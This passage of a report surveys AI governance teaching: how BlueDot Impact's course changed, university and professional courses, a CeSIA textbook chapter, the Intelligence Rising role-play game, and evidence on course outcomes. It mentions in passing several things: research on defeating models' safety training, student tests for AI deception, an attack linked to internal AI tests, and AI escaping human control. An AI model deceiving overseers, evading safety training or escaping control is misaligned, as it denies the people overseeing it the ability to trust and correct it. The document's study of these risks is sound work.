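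People also disagree about whom to trust with power. A licensing agency could protect the public from a reckless company, but it could also become a tool of the president. The treaty would need inspectors in data centres around the world, and perhaps military force to back them. People who fear AI companies more than governments may accept giving governments this power. Others may prefer private verifiers, even if their tests are somewhat worse, because they fear governments more.

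## How is AI governance taught, and what is known about the results?

Overseeing AI developers requires people who can question a company's test results and notice what the company has left out. Governments have too few of these people, and several kinds of courses now aim to train more. Free courses on frontier AI risk mainly prepare people to work on preventing catastrophes. University courses in law and policy cover a wider range of harms, from discrimination to disinformation. Professional courses teach managers to buy and use AI systems responsibly and legally.

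Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. Students on a frontier risk course might ask what else the underlying model could do, such as help someone make a virus. Law students might ask whether the patient should sue the hospital or the developer. Managers in training might ask how the hospital chose the chatbot and who was supposed to check its answers. Someone who has taken only one of these courses could easily overlook the questions raised in the others.

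### BlueDot's free course

BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs a widely copied course on frontier risk. By July 2026 it had raised $35 million and, by its own count, trained more than 5,000 people across all its courses since 2022. Students prepare alone, then meet online in groups of about eight, led by someone who knows the field.

Many more people use BlueDot's materials without applying to BlueDot. Around the start of 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated in *Who we are* that over 100 local groups were running courses from its curricula. In *AI Governance*, Nie (2024) shares slides from a course at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. The slides follow BlueDot's 2023 reading list. Britain's National Health Service offers BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025) on its training website.

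BlueDot Impact has rewritten its AI governance course several times. A participant's record, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), lists the readings and the time set aside for each week. BlueDot's *Foundations of AI Governance* lists the units for 2024–25, and its *Contested Questions in AI Governance* lists those for the 25-hour version taught in 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026, 25-hour version |
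|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Eight, then projects | Eight | Six |
| Time | About 11½ hours of reading, plus discussions and projects | 2 hours 20 minutes of reading for the unit on policy tools | 25 hours, including discussions |
| Subjects of readings | Machine learning, catastrophic risk, frontier regulation, computing power, slowing down AI | Frontier regulation, resilience to AI risks, the history of governing other technologies | Speed of AI progress, comparisons of strategies, computing power, private governance |
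| Added | | Units on current rules and on governance inside frontier companies | Units on power, races between developers, and contested questions |
| Dropped as separate units | | Non-proliferation and international agreements | How AI systems work, and governance inside frontier companies |

The reading load increased. No week in 2023 had more than 1 hour 40 minutes of reading, while BlueDot Impact's *The AI Policy Toolkit*, the 2024–25 unit on policy tools, had 2 hours 20 minutes.

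The course also became more open about disagreement. In 2023 it moved from machine learning to the dangers of AI and then to remedies. Two of the weekly titles began "Closing regulatory gaps", so students could argue about how to close the gaps but had less reason to ask whether they existed. By 2026 a whole unit consisted of contested questions:

- How should we handle open-weight models as they become more capable?
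- When, if ever, should frontier development slow down, and who should slow it?
- How much direct control should governments have over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can?
- What are the prospects for international governance?
- How should countries handle the geopolitical effects of AI that is useful but could also cause a catastrophe?

The teachers found these questions difficult too. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* listed all five without comment in March 2026, but BlueDot later marked the last three as work in progress.

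The third unit, BlueDot Impact's *The Proposal Landscape*, is about comparing plans. Students read Narayanan and colleagues on what different proposals assume, along with Delaney and colleagues' map of strategies. A lesson called "Face off" then pairs a paper on governing AI through computing power with one on private governance. In the exercise that follows, "Argue it out (with yourself)", a student who favours private verifiers, for instance, might have to make the best case against them.

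By November, BlueDot was advertising a longer course. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* describes six units, each with four or five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion, for a total of around 40 hours over six days or six weeks. Some of the increase may reflect a more realistic count of the hours. In August, BlueDot's outline still described the shorter course, but its *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* already allowed 4 hours 40 minutes of preparation for the fourth unit. BlueDot has also stopped recommending that students take its introductory course on AGI first.

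The course has covered developers' obligations mainly through companies' own policies. BlueDot Impact's *Governance at Frontier AI Companies*, from a shorter version of the course, assigned 1 hour 20 minutes of reading on subjects such as responsible scaling policies and whether preparedness frameworks work. In 2026 the first unit turned to checking developers' claims. It had lessons on METR and system cards (the reports developers publish about their models' abilities and risks), as well as one called "Beyond Corporate Promises".

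This is good preparation for reading a safety framework sceptically. It is less useful for deciding who should compensate a third party harmed by a model, because no version in the table has a unit on liability. The five contested questions also omit whether catastrophic risk deserves so much attention.

### What universities teach

Stanford University's autumn 2025 course started with that disagreement. For the first lecture, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) assigned *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people, and *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society more gradually. Optional readings included a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technology as the main source of human progress. Later lectures covered discrimination, privacy, jobs, competition, energy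 and copyright, as well as the laws of the EU, the United States and other parts of the world.

One lecture covered governance inside AI companies, including risk assessments, incident response plans, and the weaknesses of self-regulation. Its reading list, like BlueDot's, included the article on whether preparedness frameworks can "pull their weight". But Stanford's students also read research on how people defeat models' safety training, which gave them a technical reason to doubt a company's assurances. None of the first 16 lectures was mainly about compensating people injured by AI.

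Students from outside the law school wrote a philosophy paper and a policy memo, and designed a test for a capability such as deception. The test had to address a risk that mattered to policymakers and improve on existing tests, and the students had to explain how a regulator could use the results. Outside evaluators of frontier developers do similar work.

The teachers also let students use chatbots if they disclosed it, but gave a failing grade for any invented fact in their work. In tort law terms, this rule made the student strictly liable as the deployer, while the chatbot's developer faced no penalty.

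Liability is more prominent at Harvard University. The Berkman Klein Center's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a course built around three camps. "Accelerationists" expect AI to improve life dramatically, "safetyists" fear catastrophe, and "skeptics" doubt that AI will transform society and want more attention to existing harms such as bias. An accompanying speaker series includes Gabriel Weil on tort law and Tyler Whitmer on lawsuits intended to make AI safer.

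Classroom debate of this kind makes students deal with views that a reading list might leave out. But the labels can mislead, since Amodei expects enormous benefits from AI and also fears disaster, which puts him in two of the camps. Students who learn to argue as a "safetyist" or a "skeptic" might also start defending a side when they should change their minds about a particular claim.

### Training for companies

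Managers need to know what to do when their own organisation uses AI. BlueDot says its course does not cover this, but *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI* (Schiff and Shankar, 2026) does, in an online course at Purdue University. Each student plays the "AI Governance Lead" of a publicly traded company and writes a strategy of 10 to 12 pages for its board of directors. The strategy must address laws, purchasing, impact assessments and accountability.

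The course covers more than protecting the company. Students read a study of racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and must form a view on whether companies' efforts serve society. But they write for a board, so they practise explaining a risk to people with a stake in the company. Nobody in the exercise represents outsiders who bear the risk and get nothing in return. Catastrophic risk also gets little attention, appearing mainly in an optional article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears.

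Carnegie Mellon's *AI Governance* is even more practical. Much of the course covers toolkits for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Toolkits help people who have to produce a risk assessment soon, but they can also become a substitute for thought, as HSE feared when British firms asked for a template for their safety policies in the 1970s.

### A textbook chapter

The duty to manage risk is most explicit in *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. It argues that governments can't leave safety to the companies, partly because companies lack the legitimacy to decide for everyone. It then discusses outside scrutiny, incident reporting, licensing and the power to halt a dangerous project.

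One of its models is America's Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories must register at the research stage, before anyone has a product to sell. A similar rule for AI would cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. CeSIA also notes the criticism that the programme's inspectors can miss new dangers when they work from checklists.

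Another model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots report near misses confidentially and protects them from punishment. The chapter credits it with a steep fall in deaths, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much the reports contributed. Confidential reporting also partly conflicts with accountability, because people speak more freely when they face no consequences. CeSIA would handle this by making companies report severe incidents and letting staff report minor ones in confidence. Under that system, an OpenAI employee could have reported the message board in May without first proving it was dangerous.

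The chapter mentions liability only in passing and gives little space to the view that early regulation would do more harm than good. Textbooks on this subject can also become outdated quickly. The chapter describes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI at length, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and it treats the EU's Code of Practice as unfinished.

### Learning by playing a role

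The example of North and South showed why two companies might race even though both would gain by slowing down. Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, experience the pressure to race firsthand. They act as leaders of competing governments and technology companies, investing in research, negotiating and responding to crises.

Most of the players' decisions are policy actions that they make up themselves. A player acting as an American president might propose that inspectors visit both countries' data centres. The player representing China can accept, refuse or ask for something in return. A facilitator then decides what happens next, such as whether the inspectors find a hidden training run, and the players respond.

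*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes 12 recurring patterns from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. For example, races made the simulated world less stable, and players often reached international agreements that later came under strain. Cybersecurity was frequently decisive, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These patterns are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. They come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped create the game, and the paper acknowledges that facilitators can push the story in particular directions. For example, treaties will tend to fail in games run by someone who believes that countries will cheat on them. One of the three worked on 19 of the 43 games, so the games are far from independent tests.

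The facilitators' observations are even weaker evidence of what players learned. A facilitator can see a player sign a treaty in the last round, but can't tell whether the player understood why the previous treaty failed, was following a teammate, or already knew a lot about arms control. The paper leaves the evaluation of participants to later work.

The game could still be a good way to teach, because players have to act under pressure and deal with the results, which an essay does not require. To teach accountability, a facilitator could have someone play a company that another player's agents had hacked, and let that person demand an explanation.

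### Do graduates get jobs because of the course?

The most detailed figures on results concern careers. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* follows the students on a related course about making AI systems do what people intend. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, only 18 of whom were working on AI safety at the time. By early 2024, according to their online profiles and a survey, 123 of the 342 were doing so roughly full-time. That is 36 per cent, although BlueDot reports it as 37.

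BlueDot does not claim that the course caused the whole increase of 105 people. It says 85 of them already wanted to work on AI safety and that the course helped them do so sooner or better. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have changed direction without the course.

The course cost about £440 a student, or around £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20, or more if some of the 20 would have moved anyway.

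Some of the students would probably have ended up working on AI safety without the course, since ChatGPT appeared during those two years and drew many people's attention to AI. Comparing the students with the 108 applicants who did not get a place would give a better estimate of the course's effect. If 22 of those applicants, about 20 per cent, had also ended up working on AI safety, the course would have made a difference of at most about 16 percentage points, and perhaps less if BlueDot had picked the more promising applicants.

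Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing applicants who were narrowly admitted to a course with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar. A single course has few applicants near the admission cutoff, so several providers would need to pool their results. AI safety training programmes do not usually publish such comparisons.

People who run such programmes reply that their main aim is to get talented people into the field sooner, and that a few exceptional graduates may do most of the good. A comparison of borderline applicants would miss those graduates, but exceptional people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Providers could test whether their programmes get people into the field sooner by recording how many months each group took to find a first job.

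Even a convincing result would not show whether the employer gained anything. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the course changed who got the job but did not increase the number of capable people at work.

### Do students learn to judge better?

Careers are a poor measure of understanding. A graduate may get a job at an AI company through connections, or leave the field understanding it much better than before.

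Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that 67 per cent of participants in BlueDot's course attended the eighth session and half completed a project. Of the submitted projects, 56 per cent earned a "high-quality" rating. If each participant worked on one project, about 28 per cent produced a high-quality one, compared with 15 per cent on the March course. The improvement might come from better teaching, stronger students or more generous marking. The figures also do not show what the same people could have produced before the course.

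Other evidence is weaker. One student quoted in *Who we are* felt able to "hold my own" in conversations with experts, but that describes the student's confidence. University grades show how well students did by the end, but a student with full marks might have known most of the material before the course.

No published study seems to test students' knowledge or judgement before and after an AI governance course, with or without a control group. Such a study need not be expensive. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to take a course straight away or wait three months. At the start and end, everyone would read a company's account of an incident with an important fact removed, such as when staff first noticed the problem. Markers who did not know who had taken the course would record whether each person spotted the gap and knew whom to ask about it. Researchers could compare Intelligence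 Rising with an ordinary seminar in the same way.

### Does one reading list narrow the field?

Cremer and Kemp complained in 2021 that the study of human extinction relied on the values of a small and unusual group. A similar worry applies to courses on AI risk. The reading list for the first seven weeks of BlueDot's 2023 course had 35 entries. BlueDot wrote seven of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote three, and Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked there, wrote one.

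BlueDot Impact says its graduates work at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Developers and the people who check them may therefore have learned the subject from the same readings. That makes it easier for them to understand one another, but they may also overlook the same things.

A less worrying explanation for the 2023 list is that few other people were then writing introductions to frontier regulation. BlueDot has also been open about its purpose. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) acknowledges "much uncertainty and debate" and presents its readings as an introduction to reducing extreme risks, not as a survey of all AI policy. The 2026 course has more readings that compare rival strategies, and BlueDot tells students to be ready to defend and revise their views.

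This is a good answer for people who choose the course because they worry about extreme risks, but a less satisfactory one when another institution adopts the material as a general introduction. An NHS manager, for example, is more likely to deal with a biased diagnostic tool than with an AI system that escapes human control, and may not realise how much of AI governance the course leaves out.

BlueDot's measure of success could also narrow the field. One aim of its 2022 course was to motivate people to work on AI safety. A student who studied the arguments carefully, decided the danger was exaggerated and returned to her old job would not have counted as a success by that measure.
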